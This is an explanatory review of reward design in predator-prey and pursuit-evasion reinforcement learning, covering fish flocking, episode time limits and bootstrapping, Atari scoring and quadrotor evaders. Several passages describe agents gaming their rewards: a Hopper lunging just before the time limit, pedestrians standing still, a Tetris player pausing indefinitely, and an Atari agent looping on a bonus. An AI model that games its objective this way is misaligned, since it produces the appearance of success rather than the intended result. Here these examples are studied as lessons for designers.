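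Kölle and colleagues trained six fish against one predator. When each fish learned its own policy, the predator made about five captures per episode on average, compared with less than one for TurnAway. When all six shared a policy and learned from their combined experience, the predator made fewer captures, but still more than with TurnAway. The shared policy also made all the fish always swim in the same direction, which Kölle and colleagues attribute to a local optimum.

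This comparison also replaced all the fish at once, so an equilibrium could explain the result. Poor training seems more likely, because the separately trained fish did only somewhat better than fish moving at random and often swam toward the predator.

### Whether a capture penalty is enough for flocking

The SELFish fish had a reason to group because the predator was easy to distract. *Predator-prey survival pressure is sufficient to evolve swarming behaviors* (Li, Li and Zhao, 2023) did not build in this weakness. Three predators and ten prey learned at the same time in a wrap-around arena. During contact, the prey received −1 and the predator received +1. Prey received no step reward. Contact did not remove the prey or end the episode, which always lasted 100 steps. Apart from small penalties for effort, a prey's return therefore depended only on how long it spent in contact with predators.

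After 2,000 episodes, the prey swam closer together and in more similar directions. The average distance to the nearest neighbour fell from 22% of the arena's size to 19%. A measure of alignment between neighbours, which is about 0.64 for random headings and 1 for identical ones, rose from 0.65 to about 0.82. Neither measure changed when the prey trained without predators.

Besides the "survival pressure" of the title, the prey's reward included a penalty for accelerating and turning. Turning at the maximum rate reduced the reward by 0.05 per step, so 20 steps of it reduced the reward as much as one step of contact. This movement penalty evidently doesn't produce flocks by itself, given the result without predators. It may still help to align the prey once predators have pushed them together, since it discourages turning. Training prey with predators but without the movement penalty would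 show whether it does.

In an arena with walls, the prey gathered along them until Li and colleagues added a small penalty of 0.1 for touching a wall. The prey then swam in circles, somewhat like a swirling school of fish.

Mi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards*, used the same reward and looked for the mechanism behind the grouping. They placed a virtual prey, invisible to the other animals, at every point in the arena and recorded how the trained policy would turn it. The prey steered mainly by the position of the nearest predator. Each predator has a zone, the set of points closer to it than to any other predator, and the prey converged on the boundary between zones. There, a prey is equally far from two predators, and a step to either side brings it closer to one of them. When the predators moved, the boundary moved and the prey followed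 it.

So the prey seem to end up together at least partly because they all flee to the same place. A shared goal can have a similar effect. In *Foraging Swarms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Ritz and colleagues (2020) trained self-interested agents to follow a moving target. The agents formed swarms and used one another to find the target when most of them could not see it.

Fleeing to the same place explains the prey's closeness better than their alignment. Li and colleagues found that trained prey stayed aligned after the predators were gone and took this as a sign of real flocking, but the prey may have been reacting as if a predator were still there. When a prey has no predator to observe, the software fills in zeros, and a relative position of zero also describes a predator at exactly the prey's own position. Mi and colleagues used that same input on purpose to make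 prey behave as if a predator were on top of them.

### Prey that stay put

In *Collective Adaptation in Multi-Agent Systems*, Ivanov and Palamas (2022) gave prey +0.5 for eating, −1 when the predator caught them and −0.5 for hitting a wall, with no step reward. Without the wall penalty, the prey went to a corner and stayed there until the episode ended, even though they could earn a positive reward only by eating.

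Ivanov and Palamas explain that the agent settles for a reward of zero because it is the next best thing to a positive reward and takes less effort to get. But an agent has no reason to save effort unless the reward penalizes it, and this one didn't. Staying in the corner may simply have been optimal. Two meals offset one capture, so foraging increases total reward only if a prey can expect more than two extra meals for each extra capture. Alternatively, training may have stopped at a poor policy, much as a walking robot may learn to stand still. Untrained prey probably ran into the predator often and found food rarely, and may have learned to avoid moving before they learned to eat. The wall penalty got the prey moving, but this fits both explanations because the penalty lowered the reward for staying in the corner.

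Ivanov and Palamas also considered the size of the food reward essentially irrelevant as long as it was positive. This can't be right if the prey risk capture when they forage, because its size determines how much risk a meal is worth. At +5 per meal, a prey would gain more reward than it lost even if every meal led to a capture, as long as it could continue afterwards.

The study is less useful as evidence about flocking. Ivanov and Palamas compared prey that could see only their surroundings with prey that always knew where the predator was. They report in their results that the prey with limited sight formed groups and the others generally did not, but they report the opposite in their conclusions.

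*Boids of a Feather Flock Together* (van Haren, Hoogen and Pattavina, 2026) reports a stranger kind of passivity in a simulation of 100 prey. All the prey in a simulation shared six weights, three for the Boids rules and three for escape moves. The researchers evolved these weights by keeping and recombining the sets that scored best. The score was the number of prey alive at the end of a run of fixed length.

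One of the predators always attacked the nearest prey. In three of five trials against it, the best-scoring prey swam straight ahead in their starting formation and did not react to the predator. The formation spaced them evenly, so the predator could eat only one at a time, and up to about 60 were still alive when time ran out. Prey that took evasive action sometimes did better, but sometimes they bunched up and the predator ate several at once.

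This makes sense when the score is the number of fish in the group that survive, regardless of when the others die. Under the SELFish reward, a fish about to be eaten would be rewarded for every extra step it survived, even if its escape endangered its neighbours. The strategy also relied on the prey starting every run in the same formation, and on the run being short enough for them to wait until it ended.

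The predator's behaviour mattered as much as the score. When the predator aimed for the centre of the flock, where there was often no prey, nearly all the prey survived from the first generation onward. They then evolved to dodge individually and kept formation much less than prey facing the other predators.

### Rewards that evolve

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (Kanagawa and Doya, 2025), the reward itself evolves, whereas in the studies so far the researchers chose it. Each prey inherits four weights, with small mutations, that determine how much reward it gets for eating, moving, being near other prey and being near predators. It then learns its behaviour from scratch by reinforcement learning. There is no step reward or capture penalty. Prey that die early leave fewer offspring, so weights that lead to survival and reproduction become more common.

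In three of the five standard runs, most prey evolved a negative weight for being near predators, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight for being near predators and a strongly positive weight for being near other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced individual avoidance as a defence.

In one run, two lineages lived side by side for millions of steps. Prey in one formed larger groups, while prey in the other were more often alone and turned away from predators more sharply. The solitary lineage eventually outnumbered the other. This coexistence resembles the mixtures of swarming and fleeing fish that survived longest in the SELFish arena. Such a mixture can arise here because every prey has its own reward and policy.

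The evolved weights also depended on the predator's mouth width and the food supply. Against predators with wider mouths, which catch prey more easily, prey evolved more fear and a stronger attraction to one another. When food was scarce, more prey evolved to avoid each other, presumably because neighbours compete for food. When food was plentiful, most prey had a positive weight for predators.

Finally, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pits. A prey that fell into one lost 10 units of energy, a serious loss for an animal that needs 20 to 30 to reproduce. Yet in all five runs in which the population survived, the prey evolved to find pits rewarding. Uneaten food had piled up around the pits, and a well-fed prey could survive several falls, so going near them was worth the risk.

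## Time limits: what the agent learns when an episode is cut off

The SELFish fish almost never survived to their 10,000-step episode limit, so it hardly mattered how the software treated that limit. A more capable evader often reaches its time limit. The program then stops the chase while the evader is still free, and the learning algorithm has to assign a value to the rest of the chase. Many programs have used zero, which is right after a capture but usually wrong after a time limit, and this error occurs more often as the agent gets better at surviving.

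*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two situations. In the first, the limit is part of the task, as when a drone only has to stay free until a match ends. The agent should then receive the remaining time as an input, which the paper calls time-awareness. In the second, the agent should keep going indefinitely, and the designer stops episodes only to give it more varied experience. The algorithm should then bootstrap at the cut-off, using its own estimate of the final state's value.

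Bootstrapping at the cut-off takes only a small change to the code. The target for the last move becomes r + γV(s′) instead of r alone, where V(s′) is the agent's estimate of the future reward from s′, the state it was in when the episode was cut off.

### How wrong the values get

With the drone numbers from earlier, r = 0.025 and γ = 0.998, a state that is safe forever has a value of 12.5. If the algorithm treats a 500-step limit as a termination, a safe evader with k steps left can collect only 12.5(1 − γ^k), which is 7.9 at the start of the episode and 1.2 with 50 steps left. A capture 50 steps away would also give 1.2 if it carried no penalty, so the algorithm treats reaching the limit as a capture without the penalty.

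With a capture penalty alone, the error runs the other way. A safe state is worth zero, and zero is what the agent learns. But with P = 10, a state sure to end in capture in 100 steps is worth about −8.2, and the agent learns that it is worth 0 if the limit comes first. This table compares the two states with 50 steps left:

| Reward | State | True value | Value taught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step reward only | Safe forever | 12.5 | 1.2 |
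| Step reward only | Capture in 100 steps | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Capture penalty only | Safe forever | 0 | 0 |
| Capture penalty only | Capture in 100 steps | −8.2 | 0 |
| Both | Safe forever | 12.5 | 1.2 |
| Both | Capture in 100 steps | −5.9 | 1.2 |

In each case, the value the agent learns leaves out γ^k times the value of the state at the cut-off. The agent therefore undervalues its position if that state's value is positive and overvalues it if negative. With both reward terms, the state's value is positive only if capture would come more than about 294 steps after the limit.

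Under all three rewards, the agent learns the same value for the safe state and the doomed state, because they differ only in what happens after the limit. The choice of reward matters when the agent compares positions it visits at different times. Suppose an evader needs 450 steps to reach a refuge where it can never be caught. With both reward terms, it learns that the refuge is worth 1.2, about the same as a position early in the episode from which the pursuer will catch it in 344 steps. With the penalty alone, it learns that a corner it cannot escape is as good as the refuge if it usually reaches that corner late in the episode.

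An agent that can't observe the time remaining also receives conflicting targets for the same position, and it learns some average of them. Consider an evader that sits in one safe spot for the whole episode and learns by one-step bootstrapping. One update in 500 has a target of 0.025, and the others add the discounted value estimate to that reward, so the estimate settles at about 6.3, half the true value. The mishandled limit acts like a second 1-in-500 chance that the chase ends at each step, in addition to the one implied by the discount factor. Pardo and colleagues point out that this apparent chance also depends on the agent's behaviour. For example, an agent that always leaves the starting state immediately never experiences an episode ending there.

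The error can affect the policy directly when the agent learns by PPO, which compares results with the value network's predictions. If the network correctly values a safe state at 12.5 and the episode is cut off after the next move, the agent receives 0.025 and nothing more, about 12.5 less than predicted. Capture from the same state would be 22.5 worse than predicted. PPO therefore discourages whatever the evader was doing when time ran out, more than half as strongly as if the pursuer had caught it.

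How much this matters depends on both the discount factor and the time limit. With the drone numbers, the safe state loses 63% of its value on average over the episode. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 1,000 steps, which are common settings for simulated walking robots, it loses about 10%. Pardo and colleagues give similar reasons why agents often do reasonably well even when the software handles the time limit incorrectly: the limit may be very long, the discount factor may be small, or the observations may reveal the time.

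### Bootstrapping at the cut-off

Pardo and colleagues first compared the remedies on a small grid with two goals, one giving a reward of 50 and the other 20. Each move gave a reward of -1, staying in place gave 0, and an episode stopped after three steps. The agent started in a random cell and learned by Q-learning.

The agent that saw the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed put, which is the best policy for three-step episodes. The agent with neither remedy always moved toward the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach in time. It updated the same table entry whether or not the episode was about to end, so values spread outward from the goals. By the paper's formula, a cell four moves from the larger goal would end up with a value of about 12, although the agent cannot collect that reward in three steps.

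The agent that bootstrapped at the cut-off learned to walk to the larger goal from everywhere, which is the best policy if there is no time limit. Some of these routes are longer than any training episode. The agent learned them in pieces. When an episode stopped partway, the agent could estimate the reward from the remaining cells using what it had learned in other episodes.

Bootstrapping also worked for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward and staying upright. The main comparison limited training episodes to 300 steps and test episodes to a million. PPO with bootstrapping clearly outperformed standard PPO, including a version trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. Pardo and colleagues also report that a Hopper trained on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or two hours of simulated time. In another task, a ball had to push a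 cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target. In 1,000-step tests, the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard one.

Mishandling time limits is especially harmful with experience replay, in which an algorithm stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly. As the agent's behaviour changes, it runs out of time in different places, but the stored endings still reflect the old behaviour. An earlier study had found that large stores of experience greatly slowed learning in a grid task with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result over 30 runs. When they added bootstrapping at the limit, learning became much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference.

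Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, repeated the test with TD3, an algorithm that uses experience replay, on simulated robots with a 1,000-step limit. They averaged ten runs for each setting. Bootstrapping at the limit improved the results significantly, most of all for Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more easily than the robots that often fall. This fits the idea that the error grows as the agent gets better at surviving.

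The discount factor in those experiments was 0.99, so the average error in a safe state would have been only about 10%. That seems too small to explain a large improvement. The conflict between targets may matter more than the average error. A posture that should be worth 100 times the reward for one step gets a target of only one step's reward if it comes last before the cutoff.

Bootstrapping is only as accurate as the value estimate it uses. If every chase starts from the same position and stops after 500 steps, the evader may never see the situations that come up later, so its estimate for the cut-off state will be partly a guess. Pardo and colleagues recommend randomising the starting states, so that the agent can encounter situations that would normally come up only after the cut-off.

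### What an agent does when it can see the clock

If the time limit is part of the task, an agent that knows the remaining time should accept positions where it would be caught soon after the limit. With 20 steps left, an evader can safely run into a dead end that the pursuer needs 30 steps to reach. If open ground carries even a small risk of capture before the limit, the dead end is better.

Pardo and colleagues reduced this to a problem with two states. The agent starts in state A, where staying gives a reward of 0. Jumping to state B gives a reward of 1, but the agent can't leave B and receives -1 on every later step. The best policy is to wait until the last step and then jump. An agent that can't tell which step is the last does best by never jumping.

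Their Queue of Cars problem also involves risk. A car is nine slots from an exit, behind slow traffic, and its only reward is 1 for getting there. Staying in the queue moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash, which ends the episode. With one slot to go and one time step left, the car should overtake. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if waiting fails. This gets it out 90% of the time, against 88% if it overtakes at once (assuming that the car stays where it is when it neither advances nor crashes). PPO with the remaining time as an input learned to adjust its risks to the time left. Without that input, it settled on a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking that varied with the random seed.

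In tests on 19 standard control tasks, the clock made PPO's learning better and more stable. With γ = 0.99, PPO often performed about equally well with and without the clock at first, but standard PPO stopped improving as its agents began to reach the time limit. With γ = 1, standard PPO often failed badly. Its Hopper learned to stand in place and collect the reward for staying upright. The Hopper with a clock learned to throw itself forward just before step 300, which gained it some extra distance before it fell.

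This lunge is correct if the task is to get as far as possible in 300 steps, but it is a flaw if the robot is supposed to keep hopping, because the robot falls immediately after the limit. Towers and colleagues make the same point with a racing car. If the race ends at the finish line, it doesn't matter whether the car would crash just beyond it. If the designer marks the end as a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race continued, which is safer but slightly slower within the race.

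For an evader, the designer has to decide whether capture just after the limit would matter. It would for a drone that trains in ten-second episodes and later has to avoid a pursuer for a minute, but not for a player in a timed match. Hiding the clock doesn't reliably prevent last-minute risks, because the agent may infer the time from something else, such as how far it has travelled. Bootstrapping removes the reason for taking those risks, to the extent that the value estimates are accurate. A designer can check by running the trained agent past its usual limit, for instance in episodes twice as long, as in a drone test in the next section.

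### How software marks the end of an episode

Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, was for years the most widely used interface for these experiments, but it made the correct treatment awkward because it returned a single "done" flag at the end of an episode. The Farama Foundation's *Gym Migration Guide* explains that a training program could not tell from this flag alone whether to bootstrap. Version 0.26 replaced it with separate flags for termination and truncation. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* adds that a limit inherent in the task counts as a termination, and that the state must then include some representation of the remaining time.

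The two flags help only if the training program uses them. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) describes a library that calculates how much credit each action deserves. After a truncation, the library bootstraps from an estimate that the calling program must supply, because the next entry in memory already belongs to a new episode. If the library used that entry by mistake, an evader that was cornered at the cut-off would get credit for the open space where its next chase begins. The library also bootstraps when a batch of experience ends in the middle of an episode, which is neither a termination nor a truncation.

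Zehnder warns that errors in this kind of calculation tend to produce plausible numbers instead of crashes, so simple tests can miss them. These errors are still easy to make in 2026. PufferLib 3.0, a fast training library that Zehnder used for comparison, has one "done" flag per step and no way to supply a value at a truncation. Even with Gymnasium, some users accept the error and don't bootstrap, an option that the Farama Foundation's *Deep Dive* mentions as simpler to program. That may be reasonable when the time limit is long compared with the horizon set by the discount factor, but it would be a poor choice with the drone numbers.

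### Agents that wait for the limit

A time limit can also make doing nothing worthwhile. *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) studies how to reward simulated pedestrians for reaching their goals with as little energy as possible. For each kilogram of body weight, a typical person uses 2.23 joules per second when standing still and an extra 1.26v² when walking at v metres per second. The simplest reward is minus the energy used on each step, and the episode ends when the pedestrian reaches the goal or after 200 steps (20 seconds).

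The most efficient walking speed is 1.33 metres per second, which uses about 3.35 joules per kilogram for each metre. Standing still for 20 seconds uses 44.6 joules per kilogram. Without discounting, a pedestrian more than 13.3 metres from its goal uses less energy by standing still for the whole 20 seconds, although it could walk twice that far in the time. Kwiatkowski and colleagues give the general rule that the time limit must be more than twice the time needed to reach the goal at the most efficient speed. Discounting makes the problem worse, because the effort of walking comes now and the saving comes later. With γ = 0.99 per step, walking at 1.33 metres per second is better than standing still only if the goal is within about 7.5 metres.

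Training can also produce a pedestrian that stands still when walking would be better. An untrained pedestrian moves about without reaching its goal, so it is penalized for the movement as well as for the full 20 seconds. It hasn't yet learned to shorten the episode, but it can save energy by slowing down, and eventually it stops.

In all five test scenes, pedestrians trained on the energy cost ended up standing still, even with a one-off reward for reaching the goal. Their average energy score, which included a penalty for not finishing, was between 450 and 463. Pedestrians that first learned to navigate, and were also rewarded for progress toward the goal, scored between 58 and 111.

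A further experiment by Kwiatkowski and colleagues helps to separate the two explanations. They taught pedestrians to cross a crowded circle, then switched them to the pure energy reward. The pedestrians soon stopped walking with γ = 0.99, but with γ = 1 they kept walking and did as well as under the best reward. Both groups had already learned to reach their goals, so in that scene, at least, the first group stopped because of discounting and not because it had failed to discover the goal.

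Their remedy was a final penalty for pedestrians that had not arrived, equal to the energy they would need for the rest of the trip. This is much like bootstrapping at the cut-off, with a formula in place of a learned estimate, and it too depends on the estimate being right. One version assumed a straight walk at the best speed. This made the penalty too small in a crowd, and pedestrians exploited it by approaching the goal slowly. Another version used the pedestrian's own average speed toward the goal. It worked better, but the designers had to set a minimum of 0.1 metres per second for this speed. Otherwise a pedestrian that had hardly moved would get an enormous penalty, and one that had walked away from its goal would get a reward.

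In 2013, the programmer Tom Murphy found another kind of stalling in a program that plays Nintendo games by searching rather than by reinforcement learning. The program uses a recording of a person playing to find numbers in the game's memory that tend to go up, such as the score. It then tries many sequences of button presses in an emulator and picks those that raise the numbers most. In Tetris, it never completed a line, and it paused the game indefinitely just before the next piece would have ended it.

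Pausing was useful in another game, Bubble Bobble, because the program had a good move to wait for, unlike in Tetris. It stopped in a dangerous position for about a thousand frames until its search found a good sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters.

An agent with a step reward would probably pause the game if paused steps count as survival, since it keeps earning rewards and nothing can catch it. A capture penalty alone also favours pausing over being caught. A time limit wouldn't change this, because the agent could stay paused until the episode ended. The designer would have to remove the pause button or give the step reward only while the game is running.

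### Time limits in Atari scores

Researchers often compare algorithms by their scores on Atari games in the Arcade Learning Environment, which has an optional cap on episode length because a few of the games might otherwise never end. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) found that most studies at the time stopped play after 30 minutes, while a well-known set of guidelines used five minutes.

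In games such as Atlantis and Enduro, trained agents never die, and their scores are roughly proportional to the time allowed, so the same agent scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five. Several leading algorithms had almost identical scores on Atlantis because they all survived until the time limit, and the small differences between them did not reflect skill. Human record holders had played for several hours.

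Toromanoff and colleagues proposed a standard called SABER, which in practice lets an episode run for up to 100 hours. They tested Rainbow, a widely used form of deep Q-learning, and their own extension of it, Rainbow-IQN. They measured scores on a scale where random play is 0% and the human world record is 100%:

| Limit on play | Rainbow, median | Rainbow, mean | Rainbow-IQN, median | Rainbow-IQN, mean |
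|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2.35% | 14.86% | 2.61% | 17.62% |
| 30 minutes | 2.61% | 17.09% | 2.81% | 20.18% |
| No limit (SABER) | 2.83% | 24.54% | 3.13% | 30.89% |

Removing the limit raised the means much more than the medians. Most of the gain came from a few games in which the agent could survive for a very long time. The means would have risen further if the standard did not cap scores in endless games at 200% of the record. With no limit, Rainbow-IQN beat the world record in four games, compared with one under a 30-minute limit and none under a five-minute limit. It also learned to play Asteroids indefinitely in all five training runs, which Rainbow never did.

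SABER also ends a training episode only when the game is over. Many Atari games give the player several lives, and several well-known agents had been trained on episodes that ended when the agent lost its first life. Under that earlier rule, the algorithm assigns zero value to everything after the death, which works like a capture penalty equal to the rewards the agent would have earned afterward. When Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with SABER's rule and two other changes, its median score at 30 minutes fell from 4.20% to 2.61%, but they did not test how much of the drop came from each change.

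SABER stops an episode after five minutes without any reward, partly because a bug can freeze the game BattleZone for more than 20 hours. The limit also shortens the waiting in Tennis, where agents learn not to serve because early in training they lose far more points than they win. But it doesn't give them a reason to serve, since a score of zero is still better than a loss.

The rule doesn't stop agents that stall while collecting rewards. In Bank Heist, the agent found a bonus that reappeared whenever it changed level, and it collected that bonus repeatedly until time ran out. Toromanoff and colleagues saw similar loops in four other games. The rule would be useless in a survival task with a step reward, because the agent earns a reward on every step, even when it is stuck.

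Scores on the record-based scale rose quickly after 2019. *GDI* (2021) used it to compare agents from the original deep Q-network to MuZero, and *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) lists two agents with medians of about 50%. But the episodes behind these scores may still differ in length. Two agents in the review scored more than 3.8 million on Atlantis. Toromanoff and colleagues had argued that even 2.3 million was impossible in 30 minutes, so those agents probably played for longer.

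## Drones that evade a pursuer

The drone numbers in the earlier examples come from *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues trained quadrotors, drones with four rotors, to chase and evade each other in simulation, then flew them in a real room. The two drones are identical, each about 10 cm across and 40 g. The arena is 3.6 by 4.8 metres and 2.1 metres high. In simulation, the pursuer captures the evader when their centres come within 10 cm of each other.

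Each drone's policy sets its roll, pitch and yaw rates and its thrust fifty times a second. The policy receives the drone's position, orientation and motion, and the opponent's relative position and velocity, but not the time left in the ten-second episode.

### The evader's reward and the four endings

The evader receives 0.025 per step and −10 for capture. Leaving the arena also gives −10 and ends the episode, so a cornered evader gains nothing by flying out before the pursuer reaches it. To discourage jerky flying, the reward function subtracts 0.001 for each radian per second of rotation and 0.002 times the change in the commands since the last step. Even if the drone rotated at the highest rate it can command and reversed every control on every step, these penalties would total only about 0.017 per step. The net reward for surviving a step is therefore always positive, so the evader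 never has the incentive, described earlier, to run into the pursuer to avoid further penalties.

An episode ends when the pursuer catches the evader, when either drone leaves the arena, or when time runs out. For the evader, the episode terminates if it is caught or leaves the arena, but a timeout or the pursuer's exit only truncates it, so the algorithm bootstraps from the estimated value of the final state.

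Timeouts count as truncations because the chase itself has not ended, and the same reasoning applies when the pursuer leaves the arena. Suppose the pursuer is about to catch an evader whose position is worth −8, but overshoots and flies out. If the algorithm treated this as a termination, the evader's expected return would jump from −8 to 0, and it would learn to lure pursuers over the boundary. For a safe evader whose position is worth 12.5, the same exit would reduce the expected return to 0. With truncation, the evader gets credit for roughly what its position was worth, so it has little reason to cause or prevent the pursuer's exit.

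The win rates count a pursuer's exit as a win for the evader, although the evader receives no reward for it.

### Results in simulation and in 42 flights

The drones trained over 13 generations, each time against fixed opponents from earlier training. The study compared always using the latest opponent, sampling equally from all earlier ones, and using a prioritised mixture that favours opponents the drone tends to lose to. Each method's final pursuer and evader then played the learned drones from the other two methods. With the prioritised mixture, the lower of the two roles' win rates averaged 0.59, so its evaders won at least 59% of these chases on average. The corresponding averages were 0.40 with equal sampling and 0.27 with only the latest opponent. All three methods used the same reward, so these differences come from training.

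The researchers then flew the drones for up to 12 seconds at a time. They increased the capture distance to 15 cm because the propeller guards can touch before the centres come within 10 cm. A learned evader took part in 24 of the 42 flights:

| Pursuer | Evader | Captures | Evader lasted 12 s | A drone left the arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritised | Prioritised | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Prioritised | Equal sampling | 2 | 0 | 3 |
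| Prioritised | Latest opponent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal sampling | Prioritised | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Latest opponent | Prioritised | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Steered by a person | Prioritised | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Hand-written | Prioritised | 0 | 2 | 0 |

No learned evader lasted 12 seconds against the prioritised pursuer. The prioritised evader lasted the full time in eight of eleven flights against the other pursuers.

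In the remaining 18 flights, the prioritised pursuer chased drones that hovered, flew in circles, followed a person's commands or used a simple hand-written rule. The hand-written evader moves as though the pursuer and the walls repel it. It escaped once in five flights, and its flights lasted 5.7 seconds on average, compared with 4.3 seconds for the prioritised evader against the same pursuer. Five flights each are too few to tell whether the learned policy is worse than the simple rule. In simulation, the same pursuer caught the hand-written evader more often than the learned ones.

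### Doubling the episode to 20 seconds

The researchers extended simulated chases from ten seconds to twenty to see whether ten was long enough to judge a chase. The chases started from positions throughout the arena. The prioritised pursuer caught the learned evaders in 43% of chases within ten seconds and 44% within twenty. Against the hand-written evader, the capture rate rose from 71% to 74%.

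An evader could exploit the time limit by taking risks that lead to capture just after the episode would usually end, much as the Hopper that could see the clock threw itself forward just before the end. If the learned evaders had often done this, the pursuer would have caught many of them soon after the ten-second mark. The small increase in captures is evidence that they didn't. This fits their training, since they could not see the clock and the algorithm bootstrapped at timeouts. But the study included no evaders trained without bootstrapping, so the test can't show that bootstrapping prevented last-minute risks.

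The strength of this evidence depends on how many chases were still in progress at ten seconds. The 57% without a capture include chases that had already ended because a drone left the arena. If nearly all of the 57% were still in progress, the pursuer caught fewer than one in fifty of the remaining evaders during the next ten seconds. If most had already ended, the one percentage point of captures added in that time could be a substantial share of the chases still in progress.

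The test also can't distinguish an evader that has got away from one that is stalling. A drone that circles just out of reach would count as free however long the test ran. A step reward doesn't discourage this, because the evader earns the same 0.025 per step whether the pursuer is 20 cm away or on the far side of the room. A designer who wants the evader to break off the chase or reach a destination has to add a term to the reward.

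### Crashes and walls

In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz, 2026), the evader loses 10 when the pursuer catches it in a net and 30 when it crashes or leaves the arena. On each step it receives 0.001 for every metre between it and the net, rather than a fixed reward.

The distance reward is small compared with the capture penalty. The policy acts 100 times a second with γ = 0.99, so staying 4 metres away forever gives a discounted return of only 0.4. This discount factor also makes the evader short-sighted, because a capture three seconds away reduces its return by only about 0.5.

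Gavin and colleagues gave neither drone a reward when the other crashed, because they wanted the drones to learn to chase and evade instead of forcing each other to crash. Even so, most of the learned evader's successes in their 8-metre arena came from the pursuer crashing. Against the learned pursuer, the evader avoided capture in 16.5% of 10,000 episodes. The pursuer crashed in 14.2%, and the evader lasted the full ten seconds in 2.3%. Against a hand-written pursuer that flies straight at its target, the evader succeeded in 40% of episodes, nearly all because of crashes.

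These numbers don't show that the evader learned to cause crashes. The hand-written pursuer ignores the walls, and crashed even more often when it chased an evader that follows a fixed rule. But withholding a reward for the crash may not remove the incentive to cause one, because if the algorithm treats the pursuer's crash as a termination worth zero, an evader about to lose 10 still benefits. Treating the crash as a truncation, as *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* does with the pursuer's exits, largely removes this incentive if the value estimates are accurate.

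In the larger arena, 40 metres across, the evader's learned policy was not optimal, because hovering worked far better against the same pursuer. The learned pursuer caught the learned evader in 66.5% of episodes but caught a hovering drone in only 20.7%. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the pursuer had probably never encountered a stationary target in training, because the evader was always trying to escape. An evader that started hovering during training might soon have lost this advantage, since the pursuer was learning too.

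The evader also quickly learned to stay safe by flying close to the walls, which the pursuer avoids because leaving the arena carries a large penalty. Gavin and colleagues added a buffer zone along each wall in which only the evader receives a penalty, which grows exponentially as the wall gets closer.

Gavin and Bronz kept the buffer zone when they trained three pursuers to work together against one evader, and they still gave no reward for an opponent's crash. The arena was 32 metres across, but the buffer zone left the evader a space only 12 metres across and 6 metres high. The pursuers learned to exploit this by splitting up, driving the evader toward the edge of its permitted space and positioning themselves to catch it when it turned back. The penalty stopped the evader from flying close to the walls but made it easier to predict. A real intruder would have no reason to respect an invisible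 boundary, so pursuers trained this way might do worse against one. Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that confining the evader is a strong assumption that affects how the drones behave.

They also replaced the evader's distance reward with the step reward of 0.04 described earlier. Their best evader lasted ten seconds in 96.6% of episodes against simple pursuers that fly toward it while avoiding walls and one another. Against the best team of trained pursuers, it lasted ten seconds in 3.4% of episodes and was caught in 88.4%. It's unclear from these results whether the step reward worked better than the distance reward, because the number of pursuers, the arena and the training method also changed.

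### Rewards for distance and for surviving to the limit

Distance matters much more in the reward that Gonultas and Isler (2024) gave an evader on the ground in *Learning to Play Pursuit-Evasion with Dynamic and Sensor Constraints*. The pursuer is a simulated car, and the evader is a point that can accelerate in any direction. They move in a 20-by-20-metre square, and each sees only a wedge of space in front of it.

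At each step of this zero-sum game, the evader gains 1 plus its distance from the pursuer in metres. It loses 1,000 if it is caught and gains 1,000 if it lasts 500 steps, so surviving a final close encounter is worth 2,000 more than being caught in it. At a distance of 10 metres, the evader gains 11 per step, and without discounting, 91 steps offset a capture. The players observe the time, so the evader can learn to take greater risks near the end.

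The learned evader tended to hide near a corner and leave only when the pursuer came to check. The learned pursuer caught it in 58% of episodes, compared with 63% for an evader that ran directly away whenever it saw the pursuer. The learned evader also lasted longer on average. But it often trapped itself in the corner, even in tests where it was clearly faster than the pursuer. Gonultas and Isler changed the speeds in those tests without retraining, so the evader was using a policy it had learned when it was slower.

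The distance reward may have encouraged this behaviour, since a corner is often the farthest point from the pursuer. Hiding also makes sense when the pursuer has a limited field of view. Training the same evader without the distance reward would help separate the two explanations.

In *Learning Vision-based Pursuit-Evasion Robot Policies*, Bajcsy, Loquercio and colleagues (2023) trained a four-legged robot to chase people and other robots. One of its simulated opponents, an evader, received twice its squared distance from the pursuer as a reward on every step and −80 for being caught. At 4 metres the reward is 32 per step, so half a second at that distance offsets the penalty. Capture lowers the evader's total reward mainly by ending its distance rewards.

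Squaring the distance also encourages gambles. Staying 4 metres away earns 32 per step, but an even chance of being 2 or 6 metres away earns 40 on average. The simulation took place on an infinite plane, so this evader had no corner to run into. It was also slower than the pursuer, so it could not keep widening the gap indefinitely, as the prey in the next section do.

When pursuers had full information about positions and faced the kind of evader they had trained against, they caught the learned evader about as quickly as a randomly moving one. An evader computed with a solver for two-player games was much harder to catch. But Bajcsy and colleagues mainly wanted opponents that would train the robot well, and when the robot had to rely on its camera, it learned least from the solver's evader.

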